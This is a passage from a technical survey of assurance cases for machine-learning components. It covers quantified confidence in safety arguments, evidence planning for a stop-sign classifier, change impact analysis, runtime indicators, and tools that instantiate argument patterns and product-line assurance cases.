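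Herd and colleagues consider the method of Idmessaoud and colleagues more laborious than their own, because it requires a judgement about the link from each premise to the conclusion and another about the link from all the premises together. But their method also needs more judgements as the argument grows. They acknowledge that several of their formulas assume independent evidence, an assumption that fails when metrics come from the same data set or model.

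### Objections to quantified confidence

Decision-makers may be tempted to set a pass mark for numbers like these. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) of NASA examined whether twelve techniques were fit for deciding if a system should enter service. Six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative, one used weighted averages, and five used Bayesian networks, which model how the probabilities of different claims depend on one another. They reproduced the published examples where they could, then changed them slightly to look for implausible results. They found counterexamples for nine techniques. Of the other three, two had no worked example they could repeat, and one had an example that did not suit the test.

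One of the counterexamples is an argument over 21 hazards. When the evidence is good throughout, the top goal's "sufficiency", the technique's measure of belief, is 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence strongly against the claim. The sufficiency fell only to 0.765 and the argument was still acceptable under the technique, because the good evidence for the other 20 hazards masked the evidence that this one was dangerous.

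They next treated nineteen of the satisfactory hazards as a single hazard. The system and the evidence about its behaviour stayed the same, but the sufficiency fell to 0.079 and the technique rejected the argument. In a test of another technique, they cut confidence in the completeness of the hazard analysis from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

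Graydon and Holloway wrote years before Idmessaoud and colleagues, so their results do not apply directly to the newer method. The formula given earlier for joint premises avoids masking, because one sub-goal with a belief of 0.05 keeps the parent at or below 0.05. However, its result still depends on how an engineer divides up the hazards. If each hazard has a belief of 0.8, three hazards give a parent belief of 0.51, and twenty-one give one below 0.01.

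Graydon and Holloway also found no trustworthy source for figures on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim. Few of the papers explained how to turn a score into a decision, so a reader could not tell whether 80 per cent was ample or far too little. Graydon and Holloway warned that people may trust precise-looking numbers more than an equally uncertain verbal assessment.

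### The reply from Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, accept much of this criticism but think numbers are still useful if they come last. In Assurance 2.0, the team calculates confidence only after it has dealt with defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt the argument, and checked that every claim follows from its support. With the dangerous hazard among the 21, the team would stop before calculating anything, because nobody could judge that hazard's sub-goal to be true.

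This works for extreme cases, but if a sub-goal has a confidence of 0.6, someone has to decide whether that is enough to call the claim true, and Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold. They expect the calculation to expose weakly supported claims that passed the logical check, so the team can re-examine them.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed their formulas for confidence. In their 2020 manifesto, they calculated confidence in the top claim by multiplying the confidences in all the claims that rest directly on evidence. They no longer recommend this for general use, because the result is always very low in a large argument and hardly reflects the argument's structure. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-goals support their parent. The table shows the results for three sub-goals with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

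| Relation between the sub-goals | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, dependence unknown (worst case) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| All needed, independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.61 |
| Each depends on the success of those before it | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Separate, equally important parts of the problem | Average of the three | 0.85 |
| Address the same concerns, with complete overlap | Largest of the three | 0.90 |
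| Independent checks on the parent claim | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

The third row uses 0.89 and 0.95 because confidence in each later sub-goal is higher once the earlier ones have succeeded. The last row is attractive to a team that has kept two branches, such as testing and a proof, but its result depends heavily on the branches being independent. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, two checks with 49 per cent confidence each give a combined confidence of 74 per cent if they are independent. Without that assumption, it could be anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent.

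Their answer to the objection about dividing hazards is weaker. They call the example contrived and argue that confidence in each part would fall if someone divided one test campaign into ten. That is reasonable for tests, but a proof that covers ten hazards is no less certain when an engineer lists them separately. Their own formula suggests a better reply. Suppose two hazards have confidences of 95 and 50 per cent and carry equal risk, so the average is 72.5 per cent. If an engineer divides the first into ten and weights all eleven equally, the average rises to 90.9 per cent. If each of the ten instead carries a tenth of the original hazard's weight, the average stays at 72.5 per cent, though the team still has to find defensible weights.

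Bloomfield and Rushby also object to using Dempster-Shafer theory inside an argument. They find it plausible for weighing evidence, but not for the steps above the evidence, because those steps are logical and because researchers have proposed many competing rules for combining beliefs. Idmessaoud's method partly meets this objection because its formulas come from explicit logical rules.

A team could express its confidence in words instead of numbers. *Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* includes a qualitative version of its method, and *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence, lets an engineer write "E1 is high" and uses fuzzy sets to carry such judgements up through the argument. Both words and numbers can mislead, however. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, in which people understood "fair chance" differently, and the Challenger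 disaster, in which managers relied on risk figures that were far too optimistic.

Graydon and Holloway proposed three tests that would provide stronger evidence than further examples. Different assessors should give the same argument similar scores, acceptable arguments for the same system should have similar scores, and systems with low scores should have more accidents. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their formulas give sensible results for the known counterexamples, but this is not evidence that the formulas would pass any of the three tests.

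### What a difference in score can justify

In the three-method example, belief is 0.03 higher for Lipschitz training than for certified robust training. An expert could remove that difference by lowering the belief in a single necessary inference from 0.97 to 0.94, which would reduce a top-level belief of 0.92 to 0.89. The choice of calculus matters more, since Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic differed by 0.06 on the same two sub-goals.

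People's assessments are also inconsistent. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment by Cyra and Górski in which 31 master's students assessed steps of arguments on a five-point scale. When the same student repeated an assessment, the two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 categories. If the five categories were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, that would be 0.16 to 0.26, at least five times the gap between the two methods. Experienced engineers may be more consistent, and averaging several experts' answers reduces the variation. If the same experts rated every method, general optimism would raise all the scores together, but a preference for one method would still bias the comparison.

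A team should therefore treat 0.92 and 0.89 as a tie and choose on applicability, cost or maturity. The gap of 0.14 between Lipschitz training and smoothing is worth testing, though it too is smaller than the students' inconsistency. The team can vary each judgement over the range its experts find credible. If the order never changes, the team can reasonably prefer Lipschitz training when the methods are otherwise equally suitable. Otherwise, it can look for evidence about the judgement that changed the order.

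A gap between such scores cannot show that one detector is safer than another, or that either is ready for the road, because the experts judged methods and arguments before anyone had measured the team's own model. A high score also cannot make up for a missing sub-goal. Quoting "0.92 against 0.89" gives a reviewer only the experts' opinions, so the justification element beside the chosen branch should give a reason that the reviewer can check, such as the norm that the guarantee covers or the number of network runs per image.

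## What the chosen argument changes in development

Because the stop-sign team chose a Lipschitz-constrained design, it now has to produce a sampling record, a spectral norm report, a certification report and a rounding analysis to support its argument. For each one, the team has to plan which activity will produce it, what that activity needs, who is responsible and when it can happen.

| Evidence | Activity | Inputs | Responsible | Timing |
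|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling record | Film stop signs on randomly chosen routes and keep one crop from each pass | Environment description; the car's camera; the detector's first stage | Data engineer outside the development team | Starts before training; the crops stay sealed until the model is final |
| Spectral norm report | Calculate an upper bound for each of the five layers | Final weights | Verifier | After training |
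| Certification report | Run the classifier on 10,000 crops and count the correct certificates | Final weights; the five bounds; the sealed crops and their labels | Verifier | After the spectral norm report |
| Rounding analysis | Bound the rounding error and recount | Final weights; the margins; the arithmetic of the car's computer | Verifier and the engineer responsible for that computer | Last, and again if the computer or its software changes |

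The sampling record is the shortest of the four documents but may take the longest to produce. If a test car passes 40 stop signs a day, 10,000 passes take 250 car-days, or ten working weeks for five cars. Ten weeks in summer would include little fog, so the team has to spread the filming over the year and start long before it has a model to test. The team should also store whole frames, because any later change to the first stage, which draws the boxes used for cropping, would change every crop.

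Engineers can also derive work from hazards in this way. A white paper from Europe's Rail (2025) describes an automatic train inspection project at DB Fernverkehr, the German long-distance train operator. The project has a separate GSN tree for each cluster of AI-related entries in its hazard log, and the leaves of the trees represent safety measures.

### By design or by verification

A team that supports a claim by design has to change the component before training it. In a Lipschitz design, the engineers can use only layers whose Lipschitz constants they can limit. Many networks contain skip connections, which add a layer's input x to its output g(x). If g has a constant of 1, moving x by a distance d can move x + g(x) by up to 2d, so the sum may have a constant of 2. Using the average (x + g(x))/2 instead keeps the constant to at most 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales values using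 statistics from the training data, also needs a limit because its scaling factor can exceed 1.

Training also changes, because it has to reward wide margins as well as correct answers. Paterson and colleagues suggest starting their detector from weights trained for an autonomous truck, but the team using the Lipschitz argument can do this only if the truck's network already meets the limits. Shrinking the weights afterwards does not help, because the margins shrink along with the Lipschitz bound.

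Support by verification does not change the architecture or training, but it adds work afterwards. If a formal verifier needed two minutes per crop, checking 10,000 crops on one computer would take about 14 days, and the team would have to repeat the check for every new version of the model. The team also finds out late whether the method works, because the verifier needs a trained network.

The main risk in the design branch comes earlier. A strict limit on the layers may reduce accuracy, and a team that discovers this after a year of filming has little time to change its approach. A trial with a small network and a few hundred crops would give an early indication, if the team keeps those crops out of the final sample.

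### The procedure sheet

Confiance.ai uses a procedure sheet to set out the work that a branch requires. The sheet for a Lipschitz design covers the objective, the roles, a checklist and the results. The entries below show how the stop-sign team might fill one in.

| Part of the sheet | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Support the goal that at least 95 per cent of stop-sign crops keep the correct label under every disturbance of size 0.11 or less |
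| Roles | A machine-learning engineer designs and trains the network. A data engineer collects and seals the crops. A verifier who took no part in training calculates the norms and certificates. A safety engineer reviews the results and updates the argument. |
| Checklist before training | Agree the limit for each layer; replace sums in skip connections with averages; record the pass mark of 9,535 |
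| Checklist after training | Freeze the weights; calculate the five bounds; unseal the crops; count the certificates; repeat the count for the car's arithmetic |
| Results | The five bounds; both counts; the versions of the model, data and software; any departure from the checklist |

This sheet is a small verification and validation plan. Verification means checking a product against its requirements, and validation means checking that the product or its requirements meet the real need. Nearly everything on the sheet is verification. The team still has to validate the 95 per cent figure separately.

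The roles depend on the purpose as well as the method. Paterson and colleagues report that when researchers applied AMLAS to the sepsis treatment system, clinicians had to work with developers and safety engineers to define an unsafe treatment. A plan based only on the model's mathematics would have left clinicians out.

A sheet also covers only the claims in its part of the argument. The goal that noise does not move the detector's box belongs to the argument for the whole detector, so this sheet has no entry for it. Nobody will run the test unless someone writes a sheet for that goal.

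### Linking the workflow and the argument in Capella

A large project would have many such sheets, and engineers would struggle to keep them consistent with the argument by hand. Confiance.ai therefore put the workflow and the argument into one model in Capella, a systems engineering tool. The software company Obeo built the necessary extension and describes it in *Modeling Verification & Validation requirements in Capella using Assurance Cases*.

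In Capella, engineers draw the workflow as activities joined by exchange items, which pass from one activity to another. The extension lets them attach properties to each item and combine these properties into conditions on an activity, which act as a kind of contract. In the stop-sign workflow, one exchange item would be the final weights, which pass from training to certification. The weights would have the property that every layer has a constant of at most 1, and certification would require weights with this property. A GSN diagram would then hold the argument that the weights have it. If the company later paid a supplier to train the network, the same condition could go into the supplier's contract.

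The extension also has glossaries for terms used in claims, contexts and assumptions, so engineers can define a term such as "defined environment" once and refer to it everywhere. It turns the finished model into a document that lists the items, their properties and the arguments for them. The tools of Mussot and colleagues also generate the plan. In 2022, Adeljouma and colleagues still listed automating the verification and validation activities as future work. Generating the plan is much easier than automating the work in it, because a tool only has to copy an item such as "film 10,000 passes" from the argument into the plan.

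IRT Saint Exupéry says the resulting link between design, verification and validation is tight and formal. Obeo's account includes an endorsement from an engineer at the institute, but neither organisation gives figures for the time saved or the errors avoided.

### When verification fails

AMLAS specifies the activities from the start, so engineers do not have to derive them from a chosen branch. They carry out the assurance work in parallel with development and can return from any stage to an earlier one. According to Paterson and colleagues, if verification reveals conditions in which the model breaks its safety requirements, the engineers analyse those conditions, decide whether the robustness requirements need to change, and collect more data to improve the model.

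Suppose the stop-sign detector scores 0.93 overall but only 0.82 in fog at dusk. If the training data contain few such pictures, the team should collect more. If the requirements treat fog and darkness separately, the team should add a requirement for the two combined and then check whether the data cover it. The team could also exclude fog at dusk, as long as the car does not drive itself in those conditions.

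A failed verification also uses up test data. If developers analyse the failures and retrain the model with those pictures in mind, a second test on the same set will probably overstate the model's performance. The team therefore needs a fresh set, which for the stop-sign classifier could mean another 10,000 passes.

Even with fresh data, repeated attempts give an inadequate model more chances to pass by luck. A team can allow for this by dividing its permitted 5 per cent chance of error among the attempts. If it plans for up to four, each must show with 98.75 per cent confidence that the model meets the requirement, which raises the pass mark by only 12 certificates, from 9,535 to 9,547. The team has to decide on this division before the first attempt.

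### Evidence in data scientists' notebooks

Data scientists produce much of the evidence for a machine-learning component, but few know the software safety engineers use to draw arguments. *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) proposes a framework called pyAC that works in Jupyter notebooks, which data scientists already use every day. A notebook combines text, runnable code and the code's output in one document.

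In pyAC, a claim has a list of suitable measures, such as detecting wrong labels. Each measure has one or more blueprints, which are notebooks with step-by-step instructions and code. A data scientist runs a blueprint on the actual data and adds a conclusion about how far the result supports the claim. The completed notebook is the evidence, and records which versions of the model and data it used. An assessor can read it or rerun it.

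Safety engineers can break the claims down completely in their own tool and ask the data scientists only for evidence. Or they can hand over a broad claim, such as "the test data are good enough", and let the data scientists break it down in pyAC.

Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate the framework on mislabeled pictures of traffic signs. The argument requires test data that the developers have not used, that represent the intended use and that are correctly labeled. To check the labels, the blueprint applies confident learning, a statistical method that uses a model's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. A person then reviews these labels and corrects any that are wrong.

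This check can bias the test if the predictions come from the model under test. If the model mistakes a give way sign for a stop sign and the label contains the same mistake, the method is unlikely to flag the label because it agrees with the prediction. Labels that disagree with a correct prediction do get flagged and corrected, and each correction raises the model's score. A team can reduce the bias by using a different model to find suspicious labels and by checking a random sample of the unflagged ones.

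The demonstration shows that a data scientist can produce evidence for an assurance case in an ordinary notebook. Jöckel and colleagues do not report how many wrong labels they found, or compare the time and quality of the work with and without pyAC, so they have not yet shown that pyAC makes producing evidence more effective.

### What a change can invalidate

The context of the stop-sign argument defines the classifier as model version 4.1, so the argument does not cover version 4.2, however small the difference. A change can invalidate evidence, an assumption, a definition, or the reason for choosing a branch.

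| Change | What the team has to redo or reconsider | What it can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with more pictures | The spectral norms, certificates and rounding analysis | The sample, if the developers have not used it |
| A noisier camera | The limit on the noise, and the sample, which came from the old camera | The spectral norms |
| Sale of the car in Norway | The definition of the environment and the sample | The spectral norms |
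| A new requirement to tolerate fog | The choice of branch, because the Lipschitz guarantee covers only small disturbances | The evidence about noise |

The effects can spread further than the table shows. Suppose the noise from the new camera has a root-mean-square of 0.8 grey levels instead of 0.5. Its norm on a crop can then reach about 0.174, which the team rounds up to 0.18, and a crop needs a margin of about 0.255 instead of 0.156. If too few crops have that margin, the team has to train for wider margins or choose another method, so a cheaper camera could lead to a redesign of the network. Jaradat and Graydon (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, warn that the impact of a change may not be obvious and that assumptions valid in one context may be invalid in another.

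Under ISO 26262 and UL 4600, engineers maintain a safety case in two phases, first analysing the impact of a change and then updating the case, according to Cârlan, Gallina and Soima. Their review of the research, *Safety Case Maintenance* (2021), found that standards gave no specific guidance on how to do this, and that engineers in industry still did it by hand, which was expensive and led to mistakes.

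### Analysing the impact

*Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (Cârlan, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that partly automates the analysis for arguments that the data are sufficient. The method starts with a change in the input space, the range of inputs the component may meet. It traces the effects on other products of the safety work, such as data sets and performance requirements, and recommends what the safety engineers should do. The team implemented it in the modelling tool FASTEN and demonstrated it on a pedestrian detector for automated driving.

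The analysis of a change to such a detector has to cover both data and requirements. Suppose road tests reveal that 2 per cent of the people the car meets are riding electric scooters, but the 50,000 pictures in the data set show only people on foot. To match that share, the team needs to add about 1,020 pictures of riders. But a rider at 20 kilometres an hour covers 11 metres in two seconds, while someone walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers less than 3. The detector may therefore have to recognise riders from further away, in which case a team that only added pictures would be testing against the wrong requirement.

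*Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (2022) proposes tagging the argument and expressing each item of evidence as a number or a logical formula. A query can then find the evidence that a change has made invalid. The paper's example is a camera-based emergency braking system. In the stop-sign argument, one formula could be "measured noise ≤ 0.11". When an engineer enters 0.174 for the new camera, the formula becomes false and the query highlights the certification report.

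Such a query finds only effects that somebody thought to express. If the government introduced a new stop sign design and no tag or formula covered sign design, every formula would stay true while the classifier failed on the new signs. The engineers still need to review each change themselves, at least to check whether the formulas cover it.

Engineers should identify the evidence a change will need before they make it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) advises doing this early, so that they can adapt their equipment or processes if some of the evidence will be hard to obtain. It also expects changes to machine-learning components to need different evidence from other changes. An engineer who corrects one line of ordinary code can often show which functions depend on that line, whereas retraining may alter every weight in a network.

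### Safety performance indicators

Many changes happen without any decision by the developers. Cameras age, trees grow in front of signs, and people start using new vehicles. Engineers can check whether the argument still holds by using safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in operation and tied to particular claims. Locherer and colleagues contrast them with ordinary performance indicators such as the true positive rate, which measure a property of the system but not whether the argument holds. Their example of a safety performance indicator is whether a person detector misses someone in five successive frames. If this happens, a claim may no longer hold, so the engineers look for the root cause and update the system if necessary.

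The threshold should follow from the claim. Suppose the argument allows the detector to miss a person in 5 per cent of frames and assumes that misses are independent. Five in a row would then have a probability of

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

At 30 frames per second, this would happen about once every 31 hours that a person is in view. If it happens every day, either the detector misses more frames than the argument allows or the misses are not independent. Either would be a reason to reopen the argument, even if nobody has been hurt.

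Counting misses in operation is difficult because a detector that overlooks someone does not record that anyone was there. Engineers can infer a brief miss if the detector finds the person before and after it, but not the most dangerous case, in which the detector never finds the person. For that they need another source of information, such as a second sensor or recordings that people check later. An indicator for an assumption may be easier to measure. For the stop-sign classifier, the car could estimate camera noise from plain areas of the picture and raise an alert when the noise exceeds half a grey level.

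Indicators also cover only the hazards that engineers already know about. Paterson and colleagues describe a decision-support system for diagnosing prostate cancer that revealed new hazards after deployment. In one, the system correctly classified a case as positive but marked too little of the tissue on its map. A count of wrong classifications would not have detected this. The discovery led to a re-evaluation of the original hazard analysis. How to monitor whether safety requirements and verification evidence remain valid throughout a component's life is still an open question, according to Paterson and colleagues.

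The EU's AI Act also requires the technical documentation of a high-risk system to stay up to date after the system enters use. Locherer and colleagues suggest using safety performance indicators as part of the monitoring plan that the Act requires. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

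### Continuous assurance pipelines

If engineers update a component often, they need a routine way to renew its evidence. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (2023) describes one for railways. MLOps is the practice of developing, deploying and monitoring machine-learning models as one continuous process. The paper combines it with systems engineering and safety assurance. The systems and safety stages follow EN 50126-1, a European railway safety standard, and the machine-learning stages draw on AMLAS.

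The German research project safe.trAIn, which worked on driverless trains, aimed to turn the process into a pipeline, software that automatically runs a series of steps whenever something changes. Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues (2024) present such a pipeline in *Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems*. For the stop-sign classifier, a similar pipeline could retrain the network, calculate the spectral norms, count the certificates, repeat the count for the car's arithmetic and put the new reports into the argument. If any result missed its limit, the pipeline would block the release.

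A pipeline that tests a new model every night should use a separate development set and keep the sealed crops for models that the team intends to release. The safety engineer has to judge whether Lipschitz design is still the right branch and whether the defined environment still matches where people drive, and record both judgements, because these judgements cannot be automated.

*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the research, uses the term "continuous recertification" for this wider pattern, in which monitoring leads to new evidence and a renewed safety evaluation. The term can mislead because a manufacturer can evaluate a component every night but cannot certify it where the law requires an outside body to do so. That body would have to approve either each update or a procedure for making updates, agreed in advance.

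### Arguments as queryable data

A pipeline can update an argument only if software can read the argument. In many tools a GSN diagram consists of pieces of text joined by lines, with links to documents. Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, instead represent it as a graph of data, using a formal vocabulary taken directly from version 3 of the GSN standard. An engineer can then ask which of the lowest goals have no solution, or which solutions are more than 180 days old. (Software that writes or configures arguments is a separate matter.)

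A better query for the stop-sign argument than one based on age would list every solution whose recorded model version differs from the version in the car. Age is easy to query but only a rough guide, because a three-year-old spectral norm report is still correct if nobody has changed the weights, and retraining the network overnight makes yesterday's report useless.

OntoGSN also has 58 rules that draw conclusions from the graph. For example, if an assumption is invalid, every claim attached to it becomes invalid too. The rules automatically propagate invalidity but not validity, which is sensible because one sound assumption doesn't make a claim sound. Another rule marks a claim as untrue when one of its assumptions is untrue. This goes too far, because a claim can be true even if the argument for it fails. The controller with three processors might still tolerate a failure even if its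 processors do not fail independently. Engineers should treat the mark as a reason to review the claim.

Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues tested the vocabulary against guidelines for such data and a list of questions users might ask. They illustrated it with an argument about the robustness of large language models. They have not measured whether the vocabulary reduces the effort of maintaining an argument or the number of outdated claims engineers overlook.

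Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, recalculate confidence while the system operates. In their example of a self-parking car, a Bayesian network combines the current light, weather and speed with uncertainty about the data and the model to estimate how likely the object detector is to work correctly. The car could then slow down or stop when confidence falls, although the argument stays the same.

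They also use simulations to refine the limits within which the car may operate, and the results show why engineers should review anything that software adds to an argument. At higher speeds in heavy rain, one learned rule permits driving when the fog value is at most 2,615 and forbids it above that. The fog value is visibility in metres, so the rule would let the car drive in thicker fog but not in clearer air. The rule is backwards, most likely because of an accidental pattern in the simulations or an error in the units.

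### The cost for smaller firms

Qualifying tools and methods for safety work costs less per product when a company uses them for many products. If, for example, it costs €200,000 to qualify a certification tool and the pipeline around it, a manufacturer with 20 products pays €10,000 for each, while a firm with one product pays the whole amount. Locherer and colleagues therefore expect the investment to suit large companies better than small ones.

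Small firms will also find the roles hard to fill. Locherer and colleagues list systems engineers, safety engineers, requirements engineers, experts in the field of use, AI experts and data scientists, who all have to work closely together. In a firm of eight, one person can be both the safety engineer and the requirements engineer. But the person who trains the model should not also verify it, so the firm may have to pay someone outside to do that.

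Monitoring also makes the firm depend on its customers. A company that makes person detectors for industrial machines needs data from its customers' factories to calculate its safety performance indicators, and it needs a way to install updates there. Locherer and colleagues note that this may not always be possible or desirable. For example, a factory may refuse to send pictures of its workers to a supplier or to stop a production line for a software update.

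They suggest starting with simple models and compact networks, which are easier to understand and may already have established verification methods. They also propose catalogues of models, risks and indicators that have worked for particular tasks and environments, which organisations could share through standards. A shared catalogue would save a small firm some of the work of choosing methods and planning tests. The firm would still have to collect its own data, because pictures from another company's factory may not represent its customers' factories.

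## Software that fills in and configures arguments

The stop-sign team could fill in its argument by hand because it had only one component to describe, but larger cases are much harder. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the case for an air traffic control system may have over 500 pages and refer to 400 documents. In a case that size, an engineer who copies a pattern and types over its placeholders has many chances to cite the wrong report or forget to repeat an element.

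Most tools automate only the filling of placeholders, and a person still decides which branches apply by completing a table, writing a rule or ticking a box. Filling a placeholder usually means finding a fact that someone has already recorded, such as the title of a report, so a program can do it if it is given the location. Deciding whether a branch applies takes knowledge of the system and its use, such as whether the car will drive in snow.

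### Generating an argument from a table

*A Formal Basis for Safety Case Patterns* (Denney and Pai, 2013) defines patterns precisely enough for a program to instantiate them. A pattern is a graph. Each node has a kind (such as goal or strategy), a text, and at most one parameter, which accepts only values of a stated type. Nodes with a parameter are called "data nodes", and nodes with fixed text are called "boilerplate". An arrow can carry a range for how many copies to make of the part beyond it, or for how many branches to keep.

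Four operations turn a pattern into an argument:

1. Replace a parameter with a value of the right type.
2. Resolve a choice by keeping a permitted number of branches.
3. Resolve a repetition by making a permitted number of copies.
4. Unfold a loop by adding another copy of the part that repeats. (A loop allows a requirement to divide into smaller requirements, which can divide again.)

The meaning of a pattern P is the set of arguments it can produce:

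instances(P) = { A : the four operations can turn P into A, with nothing left open }

The question of whether an argument follows a pattern therefore has a definite answer. Denney and Pai also require that every loop in a usable pattern has a way out, and that repeated boilerplate leads to a data node before the next repetition begins. Otherwise a program could make any number of identical copies.

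A simplified version of their requirements pattern, with invented content, shows how a program builds the argument. It has six elements:

| Element | Text | Type of node |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | The detector meets {requirement} | Data |
| Strategy S1 | Argument over weather conditions | Boilerplate |
| Goal G2, repeated | The detector meets the requirement in {condition} | Data |
| Strategy S2, repeated | Argument by {method} | Data |
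| Goal G3 | The report records a score of at least 0.90 | Boilerplate |
| Solution Sn1 | {Report} | Data |

The engineer supplies the values in a second table. Each row starts with a join point, the place in the argument where the program attaches the rest of the row.

| Join point | Condition (G2) | Method (S2) | Report (Sn1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1: the robustness requirement | fog; rain | | |
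| G2: fog | | track test | Fog report |
| G2: rain | | track test; simulation | Rain report; Simulation report |

The program uses the top row to create the goal about the robustness requirement, add the strategy S1 and attach one goal for fog and another for rain. It adds S1 only once because the repetition starts below it. It uses the fog row to attach "Argument by track test" to the fog goal, followed by the fixed goal about the score and then the fog report. The rain row lists two methods, so the program creates two strategies, each with its own copy of the fixed goal. It matches the simulation with the simulation report because both come second in their lists. The finished argument has 13 elements.

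The table must pass several checks before the program starts. Every value must have the right type, and the number of values must lie within the pattern's ranges. A join point must already have appeared as a value in an earlier row, unless it is the top goal. A report needs a method to attach to, either in the same row or as the existing method from which the row starts. Denney and Pai state without proof that if the pattern and the table meet all the conditions, the output is always an instance of the pattern.

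The guarantee covers the form of the argument but not its truth. If the fog report records a score of 0.82, the program will still put the report under the claim "The report records a score of at least 0.90".

The program also leaves out any data node that has no value in the table. An engineer can resolve a choice by entering data only for the chosen branch, but a branch also disappears if the engineer forgets to fill it in. If the car will drive in snow and nobody enters "snow" in the top row, the argument will have no goal about snow and no sign that one is missing. Denney and Pai mention an alternative that would keep nodes without values and mark them as uninstantiated. That would be safer where the pattern has a separate node for each necessary sub-goal, but it would not reveal a value missing from a list.

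In *Safety Case Patterns* (2015), Denney and Pai describe how they built this method into AdvoCATE, NASA's toolset for assurance cases. An engineer can enter the values interactively or have the program read them from a table. The types can come from an ontology, a formal vocabulary that might distinguish an informal requirement from its mathematical version. Their *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) reports the use of AdvoCATE in real projects on unmanned aircraft.

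They expect reviewers to benefit too, because looking for fallacies is easier in a small pattern than in a large argument. With 50 weather conditions and one method for each, the example would grow to 202 elements, while the pattern would stay at six. Reviewers would still have to check the values in the table.

### Taking the values from design models

Someone has to type the values into the table, even though much of its content already exists in design documents. In *Weaving an Assurance Case from Design*, Hawkins, Habli and colleagues therefore take the values directly from the models that engineers use to design and analyse a system.

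Their program needs the pattern in a machine-readable form, a set of information models, and a "weaving model". The information models might include a description of the system's architecture and the results of a failure analysis. The weaving model records how these models relate to one another and links each placeholder to a type of element in them. For example, it might link "{Component}" to the components in the architecture description.

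The program finds each element in the pattern that has a placeholder. It looks up the placeholder in the weaving model, extracts the matching information from the design and writes the completed element to a file that engineers can edit. Where the pattern has a repetition, the program counts the matching elements in the design and copies everything below the arrow that many times. If the architecture later gains a component, the engineers can run the program again to add the missing goal.

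Hawkins and colleagues demonstrate this on a controller that encrypts messages before they reach an untrusted network. The security policy forbids sending unencrypted message content to that network. One component encrypts the content, and another lets only valid routing headers bypass the encryption. The pattern contains claims that each component enforces its own part of the policy and that components can interfere with each other only along defined paths. The names and policies in the argument come from the architecture description.

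If a model is missing or exists only as ordinary text, the program leaves the placeholder open for an engineer to fill in. This handles missing information better than Denney and Pai's algorithm does, because the gap stays visible. But a hazard that nobody entered in an existing model would still be missing from the argument.

The links can also introduce errors. *The Need for a Weaving Model in Assurance Case Automation* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, 2015) says that engineers must capture the dependencies between models explicitly, completely and correctly. Suppose a machine-learning project has separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification. If the weaving model links "{Verification data}" to every element of the type "data set", the program will present all three as verification evidence in every argument it generates.

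Hawkins and colleagues also want rules for resolving choices, so that engineers do not have to rely on experience and judgement each time. The published outline of the program omits choices for simplicity. A rule could select the formal verification branch whenever the project has a proof report, but someone would first have to decide that having a proof is a good enough reason to choose that branch.

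### One argument for a family of products

A manufacturer might sell one version of a detector for cars that drive only by day in clear weather, and three others for cars that also drive at night, in snow, or both. Writing a separate argument for each version would repeat much of the same work, and ten optional features could produce up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Software engineers call such a family of versions a product line. They describe it with a list of features and a feature model, a logical formula that excludes combinations nobody will build. A configuration is one selection of features that the model permits.

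Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, apply the same idea to assurance cases. Engineers write one argument for the whole product family and give each goal a presence condition, which specifies the products that need it. The top goal in the following example is that the detector achieves its required score in every condition in which the car drives itself.

| Sub-goal: the detector achieves its score | Presence condition | Car with the night feature only |
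|---|---|---|
| In clear weather by day | Always | Keep |
| In clear weather at night | Night | Keep |
| In snow by day | Snow | Remove |
| In snow at night | Night and Snow | Remove |

The software produces the argument for one car by starting at the top and removing every goal whose condition is false for that configuration, along with everything beneath it. In *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, 2025), a goal that loses all its sub-goals becomes an undeveloped goal, so the gap is visible.

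As with pruning by hand, the remaining sub-goals must still support their parent. Murphy and colleagues require this for every configuration:

(g₁ and g₂ and … and gₖ) implies g

where g is the parent and g₁ to gₖ are the sub-goals that remain. Suppose an engineer gives the condition "Snow" to the goal "The test images represent the roads where the car will drive". The software would then remove this necessary goal from the argument for every car without the snow feature. A formal check would expose the mistake if the engineers had written the claims in logic. With claims in ordinary English, a reviewer would have to notice it.

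### Lifting a template to the whole family

PLACIDUS "lifts" each template so that engineers can apply it once to the product family. If they instantiated a pattern separately for each product, they would lose the benefit of a shared argument. Murphy and colleagues use "template" for any reusable step that turns data into sub-goals, which is broader than its meaning in the GSN standard.

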